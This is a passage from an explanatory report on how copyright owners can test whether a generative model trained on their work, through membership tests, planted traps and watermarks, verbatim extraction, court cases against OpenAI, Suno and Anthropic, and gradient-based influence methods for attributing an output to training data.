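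2. The choice of mark affected the model only through the marked item. Harry Potter's name fails this condition even if J.K. Rowling drew it from a list, because reviews and fan pages repeat it. Zhang and colleagues suggest a meaningless string in a web page's hidden code, which crawlers collect but readers never see.

Even a meaningless string can spread if another site copies the whole page. A positive result would then show that the training data contained the marked text, but not that the developer took it from the owner's site. An owner who tests many marks also has to correct for the number of tests, since 100 tests at a 1% false-positive rate produce one false alarm on average.

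### How many copies a mark needs

The test can miss real use even if its false-positive rate is low. A model that trains on trillions of tokens may retain no trace of a nine-digit number that occurred once.

Mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to their maps so they could detect copies. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tried a similar method with books in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*. They generated artificial sequences of 25, 50 or 100 tokens and inserted each one into a different public-domain book, between 1 and 1,000 times. The books became part of the training data for CroissantLLM, which has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. As controls, they generated similar sequences and left them out of the training data. The table gives the AUC of a test that compares the model's loss on a sequence with a reference model's loss.

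| Trap length | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Only the long traps with many copies were clearly detectable. Detecting them still worked better than two existing tests on whole books without traps, which had AUCs of 0.513 and 0.524. Surprising sequences were easier to detect than predictable ones. Among the 100-token traps with 1,000 copies, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable to about 0.8 for the least.

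A thousand copies of a 100-token trap come to 100,000 tokens, slightly more than the average length of the books. A novelist couldn't publish a book with that much added text, but a website could hide it from readers. Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a standard web crawler picks up a trap from an invisible part of a page. A developer who deletes repeated passages would also remove the trap, although most developers look only for duplicate documents. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) develops "fuzzy" traps, whose copies differ slightly, so exact matching would miss them.

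In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) have the owner of a collection add the same random string to each document. An examiner then compares the model's loss on that string with its loss on other random strings. In small models trained for the study, the evidence grew stronger with the number of marked documents, but gained little beyond 200. Longer strings also helped, because average loss varies less among long random strings. The evidence was stronger in larger models and weaker with larger training sets.

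Wei and colleagues tested a much larger model, BLOOM, by looking for random-looking strings that were already in its training data. BLOOM is an open model with 176 billion parameters, trained mostly on public data. Some of that data comes from StackExchange, where programmers post computer-generated codes called hashes. They compared BLOOM's loss on these hashes with its loss on random codes of the same length. For hashes that occurred more than 90 times, the loss reliably differed by at least two standard deviations. For one 128-character hash, it differed by ten standard deviations, even though the hash occurred only 12 times.

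BLOOM needed far fewer copies than CroissantLLM, probably because it has over 100 times as many parameters and trained on about an eighth as much text. The copies also came from different documents, whereas two hashes repeated many times within a single document left weak traces. Owners can't know before publishing how large the next generation of models will be, so they have to guess how many copies to plant. Two standard deviations is a modest standard of proof, since it allows a false-positive rate of up to 5%.

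Both methods require token probabilities, which commercial services often withhold. Watermarking the text can avoid this requirement. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into green and red lists, and the owner uses a language model to reword the text so that it contains slightly more green words than usual. A model that trains on the text may then use more green words too, which an examiner can detect by counting them in its answers. Zhang and colleagues give an example of a passage with 28 green tokens where a human writer would use about 9. The probability of this happening by chance is about $7\times10^{-14}$.

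Zhang and colleagues report that such a watermark is detectable even if only 5% of the training text carries it, but 5% of a commercial model's training text is far more than any newspaper has ever published. Several newer papers also report strong results. The methods in *Leave No TRACE* (2025) and *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) need only the model's outputs, and both target fine-tuning, where a small dataset has a large effect. The method in *Perturb Your Data* (2025), which chooses among paraphrases of the owner's text, flagged every dataset that the model had trained on and no others. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports an AUC above 0.86 even after the marked text is fully paraphrased.

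Planted marks can't help with a song from 2015, which is already in circulation without one. A songwriter could mark future releases, but these experiments all used text. In a recording, the mark would have to be inaudible and still survive compression and the conversion of sound into tokens. Even a perfect mark would only prove that the song was in the model's training data, without connecting it to any particular track the model generated.

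### Long passages word for word

A work that is long and unpredictable enough can act as its own mark. Zhang and colleagues treat extraction, which means getting a model to output a training item, as another version of the ranking test. Let $P$ be the set of prompts that the examiner tries and $U$ the set of outputs that could plausibly follow them. If a model that never trained on the work were equally likely to produce any output in $U$, then the chance of a false positive would be roughly

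$$\text{FPR}\lesssim\frac{|P|}{|U|}$$

The number of plausible outputs grows exponentially with length. If four different tokens could plausibly come next at every step, there are $4^{50}$, or about $10^{30}$, plausible passages of 50 tokens. An examiner who tried a million prompts would have only about a $10^{-24}$ chance of getting the right passage by luck.

Real text is less uniform than this. If each token has a 90% chance, as in the earlier example, a model would produce a particular 50-token passage by chance about once in 200 attempts. So a match on a list of numbers, a legal disclaimer or a common phrase proves little. A match on a chorus built from stock phrases may not prove much more, and many choruses are shorter than 50 tokens. The prompt also has to be short and must not contain the answer. Nobody can count the plausible outputs exactly, so the bound is only a rough guide.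 But Zhang and colleagues point out that extraction studies that took these precautions have reported no false positives.

A match that is too long to be luck can still come from somewhere other than the original. People quote famous passages in reviews, essays and fan pages, and copy lyrics onto hundreds of websites. A model could learn the first page of a novel from such quotations without training on the novel. A match that continues through chapters nobody quotes is much harder to explain this way. Even then, the source could be any complete copy, including a pirated one.

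A good summary of a book is much weaker evidence that a model trained on the book than a verbatim passage is. Some authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarize their books. Zhang and colleagues note that a model could do that after training on the books' Wikipedia pages.

Books provide the clearest examples of long matches. Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, generated nearly all of the first Harry Potter book. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models from 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the same book nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so these figures do not rank the models by how much they memorized. GPT-4.1 also refused to continue at some point, so its weights could contain far more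 of the book than 4.0%.

### Reproduced lyrics and songs in the Munich court

In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court found that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics, which ChatGPT reproduced largely faithfully in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models don't store specific training data and only reflect what they learned from the data as a whole. The court compared the lyrics in the training data with the outputs and considered the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

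The court went beyond membership and held that the memorized lyrics were copies inside the model, even though they exist only as parameters and probabilities. It held that displaying them in answers was a further infringement, and that OpenAI, not the users who typed the requests, was responsible for the outputs. OpenAI said it disagreed with the judgment, which was open to appeal.

In July 2026, the same court ruled for GEMA against the music generator Suno in a case involving six sample compositions. According to ntv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026), GEMA complained about hits such as "Atemlos", "Mambo No. 5" and "Forever Young", and the alleged copies were hard to distinguish from the originals. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court found infringement in the training, the model itself, its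 offer to the public and its outputs. The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores an imperfect version of the original. Suno has to pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026).

For the songwriter, the Suno case is the closer precedent because it concerns music. But in both cases GEMA could show outputs that closely matched the works. A court that accepts a near-copy as proof of memorization has not decided how to treat a track that shares only eight bars of melody with a song.

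### What a developer's records can prove

Judge William Alsup's June 2025 order in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by book authors in California, relied on Anthropic's documents and admissions rather than on inferences from the model's behavior. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and had also bought and scanned printed ones. Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, meaning that US copyright law permitted it without a license, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. The authors did not claim that Claude's outputs copied their books. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, which covered about 480,000 works after duplicates and ineligible books were removed.

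The case also shows that having a book is different from training on it. Anthropic kept some of the pirated books even after deciding not to train on them. A download log can prove that a company had a book, but proving that a particular model trained on it requires a record of what went into that training run.

Suno said in a court filing that its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet. PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that in October 2026, in response to another lawsuit, the company acknowledged building its models from millions of recordings and taking audio from YouTube with a downloading program. Suno argues that this was fair use.

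If this admission makes an expert 95% sure that a song on YouTube was in Suno's training data, a negative result from a test as weak as the plain one in the previous section would lower that only to 94.9%. But "essentially all" leaves room for exceptions, and the filing doesn't name the songwriter's song.

A hacker has since revealed more about the sources. 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius*, published in July 2026, describes source code that appears to date from 2023 and 2024. One file recorded 2,013,545 clips from YouTube Music. Comments in another listed the hours of audio Suno had collected from each source, including 113,879 from YouTube Music, 62,117 from the stock library Pond5 and 12,287 from the streaming service Deezer. The listed datasets total about 382,000 hours, or less if some of them overlap.

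These are totals for whole platforms, so they make it more likely that a given song was in the data but don't prove it. It is also unclear which version of the generator used which files. Suno told 404 Media that the breach mostly involved code it no longer uses, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno scraped YouTube, Deezer to train AI, hacked code reveals*.

Music Business Worldwide reports that Universal and Sony, which are suing Suno, used audio fingerprinting to identify 61,026 of their works in its training data. Fingerprinting reduces a recording to a compact pattern of its sounds and searches for the same pattern elsewhere. The labels asked to add these works to a case that had covered 560. The judge preferred a parallel case, so they filed a second suit over 60,202 recordings in September 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against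 Suno* (2026).

Fingerprinting is about the strongest evidence that a recording was in the training data, because it compares the two directly. But it requires access to the training data, which usually takes a lawsuit. Fingerprints also generally identify a particular recording, so they could miss a cover version with the same melody and words. A songwriter who doesn't own the 2015 recording might care just as much about covers.

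Anyone can search public datasets without going to court. In June 2026, The Atlantic published a search tool and an investigation by Alex Reisner into four song datasets that AI developers share with each other. Interspace Music's *The Atlantic Launches AI Watchdog Tool to Check Songs in Training Data* lists one dataset of 12 million songs, one of nine million, and two of more than 100,000 each. The largest comes from LAION, a German nonprofit that publishes datasets for AI training, and covers 12,320,916 tracks from YouTube, according to Schmahl's article about the tool for the music-technology site Gearnews. Most of the datasets contain only links to songs, not the audio.

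A hit in the search tool shows that a song was available to developers in a convenient form, but not that any of them downloaded it, kept it after filtering and trained a model on it. The Atlantic attached this warning to its earlier tool for YouTube videos, according to beSpacific's *Search Millions of YouTube Videos Used to Train Generative AI* (2025). Sometimes a developer's own publications provide some of the missing evidence. Google has written about training models on one of the smaller collections, songs from the Free Music Archive, according to beSpacific's *The Millions of Songs Mashed Into AI-Generated Music*. A song's absence from all four datasets is weak evidence that it wasn't used, since companies like Suno also collect music themselves.

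### A track that is not a copy

Records of what a generator produced are a different kind of evidence from records of its training data. In December 2026, a New York judge ordered Udio, another music generator, to give Sony a sample of its logs by December 18. Music Business Worldwide describes these logs as records of users' prompts and the resulting tracks. Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026) reports that the two sides hired a neutral statistician to help make the sample representative.

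A representative sample could show how often ordinary users receive near-copies, whereas an expert who searches for them will report only the successful attempts. For a single disputed track, a log could also show whether the user had typed in the title or lyrics of the song it resembles. That might explain the resemblance, but it wouldn't show what the generator would have produced from the same prompt without that song in its training data.

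Suppose the songwriter had everything these methods can provide: a fingerprint match in the training data, a generator that plays back the 2015 chorus on request, and a log of the prompt behind the disputed track. The track's chorus has the same melody as the 2015 chorus but different words, chords and instruments. The melody could still have come from a cover or an older tune, so none of this evidence establishes that the track depends on the 2015 recording. Establishing dependence requires an estimate of the leave-one-out effect.

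## Computing which examples an output depended on

Influence functions estimate how the generator's output would change if the 2015 song were removed from the training data, without retraining the generator. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them from statistics into modern machine learning, and most gradient-based attribution methods are variations on its formula.

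### From removing a song to reweighting it

The derivation assumes that training found the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest possible average loss over the $n$ training items $z_1,\dots,z_n$. Now let the song count for slightly more or less than the other items, by adding its loss with an extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\theta_\epsilon=\arg\min_\theta\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta)+\epsilon\,L(\text{song},\theta)\right]$$

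Here "arg min" means the parameters that minimize the expression in brackets. At $\epsilon=0$ these are the current model's parameters. At $\epsilon=-1/n$ the extra term cancels the song's share of the average, which is the same as removing the song. The influence function is the rate at which the parameters change with $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon=0$. To estimate the effect of removing the song, we assume that this rate stays constant from $0$ to $-1/n$.

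At the minimum, the average gradient is zero because the items' gradients cancel out. A small change in the song's weight upsets this balance, and the minimum shifts to where the gradients cancel again. How far it shifts depends on the Hessian, $H$, a square table with one row and one column for every parameter. Each entry gives how fast the gradient for one parameter changes as another parameter increases, so the table describes how the average loss curves. The less the loss curves in a direction, the farther the parameters have to move in that direction to restore the balance.

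With a single parameter, the shift is the song's gradient divided by the curvature. With many parameters, the inverse of the Hessian takes the place of the division:

$$\left.\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\,\nabla L(\text{song},\theta)$$

Multiplying by $-1/n$ gives the estimated change in the parameters when the song is removed:

$$\theta_{\text{without}}-\theta\approx\frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(\text{song},\theta)$$

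The last step goes from the parameters to the track. Multiplying each entry in the gradient of the track's loss by the change in the same parameter, and adding up the products (the dot product), gives the total change in the track's loss. Because the loss is the negative log-probability, this is the leave-one-out effect:

$$\log p_{\text{with}}(\text{track})-\log p_{\text{without}}(\text{track})\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(\text{track},\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(\text{song},\theta)$$

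A positive score means the track would be less probable without the song. Many papers use the opposite sign because they report how the loss changes when an item gains weight. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025), for instance, gives harmful items a positive score.

The inverse Hessian distinguishes influence from plain overlap. Koh and Liang showed this with a classifier for handwritten 1s and 7s. When they left the Hessian out, every 7 in the training data seemed to help the classifier recognize a particular 7, and every 1 seemed to hurt, because pixel values are never negative and any two images therefore overlap to some extent. With the Hessian included, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training items. For example, thousands of songs may share a drum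 pattern with the 2015 song. If that song were removed, the others would hold the relevant parameters in place, so the Hessian discounts what it shares with them.

### The formula on five numbers

The formula can be worked through by hand for a model with one parameter, $\theta$. Suppose the training data are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20, and the model always predicts $\theta$. Its loss on an item $z$ is $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$, so the average loss is lowest when $\theta$ is the mean of the data, which is 8.

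The gradient of an item's loss is $\theta-z$. For the five items it is 6, 4, 2, 0 and −12, and these add up to zero, as they must at a minimum. The average loss has a curvature of 1 everywhere, so $H=1$. For the removal of 20, the formula gives

$$\frac{1}{5}\times 1\times(-12)=-2.4$$

The mean of the remaining numbers is 5, so the true change is −3.

| Removed item | Gradient | Estimated change in the mean | True change |
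|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | +1.2 | +1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | +0.8 | +1.0 |
| 6 | 2 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | −12 | −2.4 | −3.0 |

The gap arises because the formula approximates a curve with a straight line. With an extra weight $\epsilon$ on 20, the exact minimum is at $(8+20\epsilon)/(1+\epsilon)$. At $\epsilon=0$ the minimum shifts at a rate of 12 per unit of $\epsilon$, and the formula uses that rate all the way to $\epsilon=-1/5$, where 20 is fully removed. The true rate increases over that range and reaches 18.75 at $\epsilon=-1/5$.

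The gap arises because 20 supplies a fifth of the curvature, and the formula still includes that fifth after 20 is removed. Dividing by $1-\tfrac15$ corrects this, since $-2.4/0.8=-3$. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) starts from a formula with the same kind of correction for logistic regression, a simple type of classifier.

Every estimate in the table is 80% of the true change, so the ranking is correct but the sizes are too small. With a million numbers instead of five, the estimates would be almost exact. But in a model with many parameters, an unusual item can account for much of the curvature in some direction even if the dataset is huge, and the gap between its estimated and true change then remains.

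Going from parameters to output adds another error. Suppose the output is the number 10. Its loss is 2 when the model predicts 8 and 12.5 when it predicts 5, so removing 20 raises the loss by 10.5. The gradient of this loss at 8 is −2, and the formula gives $-2\times-2.4=4.8$, less than half the true effect. The error in the estimated mean accounts for 1.2 of the missing 5.7. The other 4.5 is missing because the formula also treats the output's loss as a straight line. Removing one song from millions should move a generator's parameters far less than this, which makes the straight line a better approximation.

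### Where deep networks break the assumptions

The mean satisfies everything the derivation takes for granted, but a deep network usually violates three of its assumptions.

1. *There is one true minimum.* Suppose the five-number model had two parameters and predicted their sum, $a+b$. Then 3 and 5 would fit as well as 1 and 7, and the model would have a whole line of equally good minima. Along that line the loss is flat, so the curvature is zero and the Hessian has no inverse. Large networks have a great many such directions, and which minimum they reach depends on their random starting point.
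2. *The loss curves upward in every direction.* In a network the curvature can be negative in some directions. Dividing by a negative number reverses the sign, so the formula would move the parameters the wrong way.
3. *Training ran until it reached the minimum.* Developers usually stop earlier, to save money or because further training would make the model worse on new data. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, the parameters of a trained network are hardly ever exactly at a minimum.

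The five-number example also shows why stopping early matters. Suppose training stopped at 7, on its way up to 8. Removing 20 and training to the end then gives 5. The prediction changes by −2, which combines the −3 from removing 20 with the +1 that longer training would have added anyway.

Researchers usually make two repairs. They replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, $G$, which treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters and never has negative curvature. They also add a small positive number $\lambda$, called damping, to the curvature in every direction so that it is never zero. The formula then uses $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}$ in place of $H^{-1}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. With a damping of 0.01, the parameters move along a direction with a curvature of 0.001 by about 91 times the gradient instead of 1,000 times. Damping keeps nearly flat directions from dominating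 the scores, but the scores then depend on the damping value researchers choose.

### What the repaired formula estimates

The repaired formula always produces a number. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, investigated what that number measures. They divided the gap between the repaired formula and true leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

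- Retraining starts from scratch, whereas the formula starts from the finished model.
- Damping holds the parameters close to their current values.
- The finished model had not reached a minimum, so retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.
- The formula follows a straight line, as in the example with the mean.
- Software computes the inverse only approximately.

Bae and colleagues measured each part of the gap between the scores and leave-one-out retraining, in models ranging from logistic regression to small language models. All five parts were small in logistic regression. In the neural networks, most of the gap came from the starting point, the damping and the unfinished training. The linear approximation and the approximate inverse usually added at most a tenth as much. A better algorithm for the inverse would therefore barely bring the scores closer to leave-one-out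 retraining.

What the repaired formula does approximate is a quantity that Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. It describes the parameters that someone would reach by starting from the finished parameters $\theta^s$ and solving

$$\arg\min_\theta\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i(\theta,\theta^s)-\frac{1}{n}L(\text{song},\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2\right]$$

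The term $D_i$ measures how far the new predictions on training item $i$ are from the finished model's. The middle term rewards a higher loss on the song, and the last term penalizes moving the parameters. The formula estimates what would happen if someone made the finished model slightly worse at predicting the song while changing everything else it does as little as possible. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes this as the exact influence on a different object rather than an approximation.

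The two quantities can differ widely. In a test on a small network trained on handwritten digits, Bae and colleagues removed 20 randomly chosen examples one at a time. The influence scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the proximal quantity and −0.55 with the effect of retraining from scratch.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are not as fragile as earlier critics believed, because many of their uses, such as finding mislabeled examples, don't require the leave-one-out effect. That is a fair defense for debugging, where a person can check whether a flagged example is mislabeled. It doesn't help the songwriter much, because the claim of dependence is about a generator that never trained on the song, not one that trained on it and then partly forgot it. Grosse and colleagues adopt the proximal quantity as their target for large language models but leave open how well it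 captures what happens in training. They expect it to miss abrupt changes, such as a model reorganizing how it represents its data.

### Making the calculation affordable

For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian has $10^{18}$ entries and would fill about four million terabytes, so no practical method computes it. Software can work out $H^{-1}\nabla L(\text{track})$ once and then take its dot product with each song's gradient, which takes far less computation than applying the inverse to every song's gradient separately.

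Koh and Liang approximated this product with an algorithm called LiSSA, which replaces the division with a long sum. Dividing 1 by 0.5, for example, gives 2, and the sum $1+0.5+0.25+\dots$ approaches the same value. LiSSA does this with matrices. Each term takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and an accurate answer can require thousands of terms.

The simplest alternative is gradient similarity, which leaves out the Hessian and takes the dot product of the two gradients. This amounts to assuming that the loss curves equally in all directions, the same shortcut that made every 7 look helpful in the digit example. It's popular because the only preparation it needs is computing one gradient per item.

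A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so storing one for every example in a large dataset is impractical. Many methods therefore compress gradients by random projection, which multiplies each gradient by a fixed random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers. The dot product of two short lists is roughly the same as that of the full gradients. The developer can compute the lists for the training examples once and then compare any number of outputs with them.

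TRAK treats the network as if it were a linear model whose inputs are these compressed gradients. Statisticians have long had good approximations of the leave-one-out effect for linear models. Park and colleagues apply one of them and combine the results from a handful of separately trained models. They wanted to replace a method that trains thousands of models on random subsets of the data and fits the scores to the results, and they report that TRAK can match it while running 100 to 1,000 times faster. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyzes the approximations mathematically for models with fewer parameters than training items. In that case, the leave-one-out formula adds almost no error. Treating the network as linear adds a lot of error, but the scores still separate very influential items from unimportant ones. Compressing the gradients too much can destroy even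 that separation.

**K-FAC** makes the curvature manageable by treating each layer of the network separately. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights, so its block of the curvature matrix has $2.56\times10^{14}$ entries. But for any one token, the gradient of these weights is a product of two short lists, the layer's inputs and the gradients with respect to its outputs. K-FAC assumes that the two lists vary independently, so it can rebuild the block from two matrices of 16 million entries each. Estimating these matrices takes one pass over the data, and they are easy to invert.

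**EK-FAC** corrects part of the error from the independence assumption by remeasuring the curvature along the main directions that K-FAC finds, which takes another pass. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC for their large language models and found it about as accurate as LiSSA and far faster. They kept the training gradients uncompressed, so they had to recompute them for each new batch of outputs. To reduce the computation, they shared each pass among dozens of outputs and searched only a fraction of the training data. They also included only some of the model's layers.

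These details can matter more than the name of the method. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of running K-FAC and EK-FAC on the same small language model. The two methods ranked training sentences almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.97, when the rest of the procedure was the same. But rankings made with compressed training gradients had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with rankings made using the batching approach of Grosse and colleagues. The comparison used few test sentences, so these numbers are rough. Still, two experts who both report using K-FAC could give a judge quite different lists of songs.

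**TrackStar** is a method for searching an entire training set. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied it to a language model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages it had trained on. The method has several steps:

1. Divide each entry of a passage's gradient by its typical size, which the training software already tracks. This keeps a few parameters with very large gradients from dominating.
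2. Compress the gradient to 65,536 numbers by random projection.
3. Estimate the curvature from how the compressed gradients vary, and correct for it.
4. Scale the result to a length of one.

The curvature estimate in step 3 includes gradients from the test questions as well as from the training passages. Chang and colleagues asked about facts with fixed templates, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country", and without the test-question gradients, many of the top passages merely resembled the template. The finished index took up 87 terabytes, compared with about 12 million terabytes for uncompressed gradients. Results for the largest model were still improving with longer compressed gradients when the researchers ran out of memory.

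### Following the training run

The methods so far start from the finished model, whereas TracIn uses the changes in the output's loss during training. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) begins with an idealized version in which training uses one item at a time. An item's score is the total drop in the output's loss over the steps that used that item. The scores of all the items therefore add up to the total drop over the whole run, which is not true of influence functions. If the track's loss falls from 100 to 40, the songs' scores add up to exactly 60.

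The idealized version requires knowing the track before training starts. Pruthi and colleagues therefore approximate each drop by the step size times the dot product of the two gradients, and evaluate it only at checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters that developers save during training:

$$\text{TracIn}(\text{song},\text{track})=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(\text{song},\theta_i)^{\top}\nabla L(\text{track},\theta_i)$$

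Here $\theta_i$ is the $i$th of $k$ checkpoints and $\eta_i$ is the step size at that point. With only the final checkpoint, the score reduces to gradient similarity. The choice of checkpoints matters because gradients shrink once the model has learned an item. In one of Pruthi and colleagues' experiments, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than scores from the last checkpoint did. A generator that has memorized the 2015 song may have almost no gradient on it by the end of training, so a score from the final model could miss it.

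TracIn can give full credit to each of several copies of a song, even if removing any one of them would change little, so it doesn't estimate the leave-one-out effect. The step-by-step version can also score two identical copies differently because training used them at different times. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that the checkpoint version avoids this.

Pruthi and colleagues also note that the checkpoint formula can estimate the influence an item would have had if it was never in the training data. Influence functions can do the same, because the calculations for adding and removing a song differ only in sign. So a high score is no evidence that the generator trained on the song, and an expert has to establish that separately.

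Other methods follow the effect of a single omission through the rest of the run. Suppose that training used the song at step $t$. Leaving it out of that step would have shifted the parameters slightly, and each later step would have changed the shift. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give the standard estimate of the final effect on the track's loss:

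$$\eta_t\,\nabla L(\text{track},\theta_T)^{\top}\left[\prod_{s=t+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_s H_s)\right]\nabla L(\text{song},\theta_t)$$

Here $T$ is the end of training and $H_s$ is the Hessian for the batch at step $s$. In the model that predicts the mean, the curvature is always 1. With a step size of 0.1, each later step shrinks the shift by 10%, so 12% is left after 20 steps. An item used late in training can therefore score higher than an identical one used early.

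This approach doesn't require the model to have reached a minimum or finished training, but it does require a record of the data order and step sizes. It also has to match how the developer trained the model. The formula above assumes plain gradient descent, whereas most modern models use AdamW, an optimizer that adjusts each parameter's step according to its past gradients. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula for AdamW, and it gave better estimates in all four settings they tested. The remaining error grows with the step size and with the number of training steps after the example, so it is likely to be largest for songs used early in a generator's long training run.

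SOURCE and MAGIC are two newer methods of this kind. SOURCE is a compromise between retracing the run and using an influence function. It divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each, so it needs only a handful of checkpoints. According to Zhu and Cangelosi, it works better for training in several stages, which is how developers build most commercial models. MAGIC differentiates through the entire run, so the developer must be able to repeat that run exactly. Sindlinger and colleagues consider both promising ways to match the leave-one-out effect more closely, but excluded them from their comparison because they don't scale well to many outputs.

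Swapping the song and the track in the influence formula gives the same number, so the song's effect on the track can be estimated from the track's effect on the song. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) make two copies of the finished model, train one to predict the output better and the other to predict it worse, and compare the two copies' losses on every training item. The method, DABGO, needs no gradients for individual items at scoring time, but each new output requires another pass over the data. DABGO ranks items by the size of the difference and ignores its direction, so a song with a high score may have made the track less probable.

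| Method | What it approximates | What it needs | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | The influence formula with equal curvature in all directions | Final weights and one gradient per item | A cheap first search |
| TracIn | The drop in the output's loss when training used the item | Several checkpoints and their step sizes | The developer kept checkpoints from the steep part of training |
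| TRAK | The leave-one-out effect in a linear stand-in for the network | Several trained models, with compressed gradients for each | The model is small enough to train several times |
| K-FAC, EK-FAC | The repaired influence formula, layer by layer | Final weights, training data and two modest matrices per layer | There are few outputs and the curvature matters |
| TrackStar | A normalized influence score with curvature from compressed gradients | A compressed gradient for every item | Many outputs need a search of the same large collection |
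| SOURCE, MAGIC | The effect of leaving the item out as training unfolds | Checkpoints from each stage (SOURCE) or an exactly repeatable run (MAGIC) | A few outputs justify a high cost |
| DABGO | The output's effect on the item's loss | Final weights and the training data | There are few outputs and no stored gradients |

A royalty system that has to score every track a generator produces would need something like TrackStar's index. An expert examining one disputed track could use a method that takes more computation, such as EK-FAC or retracing, if the developer provides what the method requires.

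### Why normalizing the scores changes the ranking

The dot product of two gradients depends on their lengths as well as on how well their directions agree. Suppose the track's gradient is $(1,0)$, song A's is $(3,4)$ and song B's is $(1,0)$. The dot products are 3 for A and 1 for B, so A ranks first. But A's gradient has a length of 5 and points mostly elsewhere. If every gradient is scaled to a length of one, A scores 0.6 and B scores 1, and the order is reversed. (Scaling the track's gradient makes no difference to the ranking, because it changes all the scores by the same factor.)

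Some examples have large gradients for reasons unrelated to the output. A long passage's gradient adds up those of many tokens, and an odd or badly predicted passage has a large gradient at each token. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that raw scores overestimate the influence of such outliers. When Chang and colleagues searched 365 million passages, scores without normalization often ranked long, irrelevant texts at the top. For only 1.5% of the facts they asked about did the ten highest-scoring passages include one that stated the fact. Normalization alone raised this to 39.3%.

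Normalization can also favor the wrong items. Sindlinger and colleagues looked at the ten highest-scoring sentences for each of a set of facts and found that 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They blame normalization, because one mention of a city makes up most of the gradient of a very short text. In a music dataset, a brief sample or jingle might similarly outrank a full song containing the same phrase.

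A raw score estimates the effect of removing the whole item, while a normalized score measures how specifically the item's effect on the model is directed at this output. In the model that predicts the mean, each gradient is a single number, so normalization leaves only its sign. The items 2, 4 and 6 then have scores of the same size as 20, although removing 20 moves the mean by 3 and removing 6 moves it by only 0.5. A normalized score of 0.6 for one song and 0.3 for another therefore doesn't mean that the first contributed twice as much to the track, and royalties divided in proportion to these scores would not reflect the effect of leaving each song out.

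## Checking influence scores by retraining

Every method in the previous section will give the 2015 song a score, and nothing in the number shows whether it is right. The natural check is to take items out of the training data, train again, and see whether the output changes as the scores predicted. Researchers have done this in several ways, and a good result can support one of three verdicts:

- *Right on average.* Items with high scores matter more, taken together, than items picked at random.
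- *Right in ranking.* Items or groups with higher scores have larger true effects.
- *Right about one named item.* The song's own score is close to its own leave-one-out effect.

The songwriter needs a score that is right about one song.

| Check | What researchers do | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | Retrain without one item and compare the change in the output with the item's score | The score of that item, if the change is larger than chance |
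| Linear datamodeling score | Retrain without many random groups of items and correlate the changes with the groups' total scores | The ranking |
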